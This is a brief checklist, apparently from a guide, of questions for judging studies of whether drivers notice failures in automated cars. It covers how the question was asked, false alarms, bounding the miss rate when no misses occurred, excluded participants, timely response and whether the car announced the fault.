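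- **What exactly did the researchers ask?** A list of possible faults gives the answer away.
- **How many people reported a problem when there was none?** Without this figure, a high rate of noticing may only mean that people were jumpy.
- **How many missed it, out of how many?** If the answer is none, divide three by the number of people to see how high the miss rate could still be.
- **Whom did the researchers leave out?** Lost recordings and abandoned rides can hide failures to notice.
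- **Did people notice in time, and did what they did next help?**
- **Did the car announce the failure?** A good result for an alert does not apply to a fault that the car never detects.
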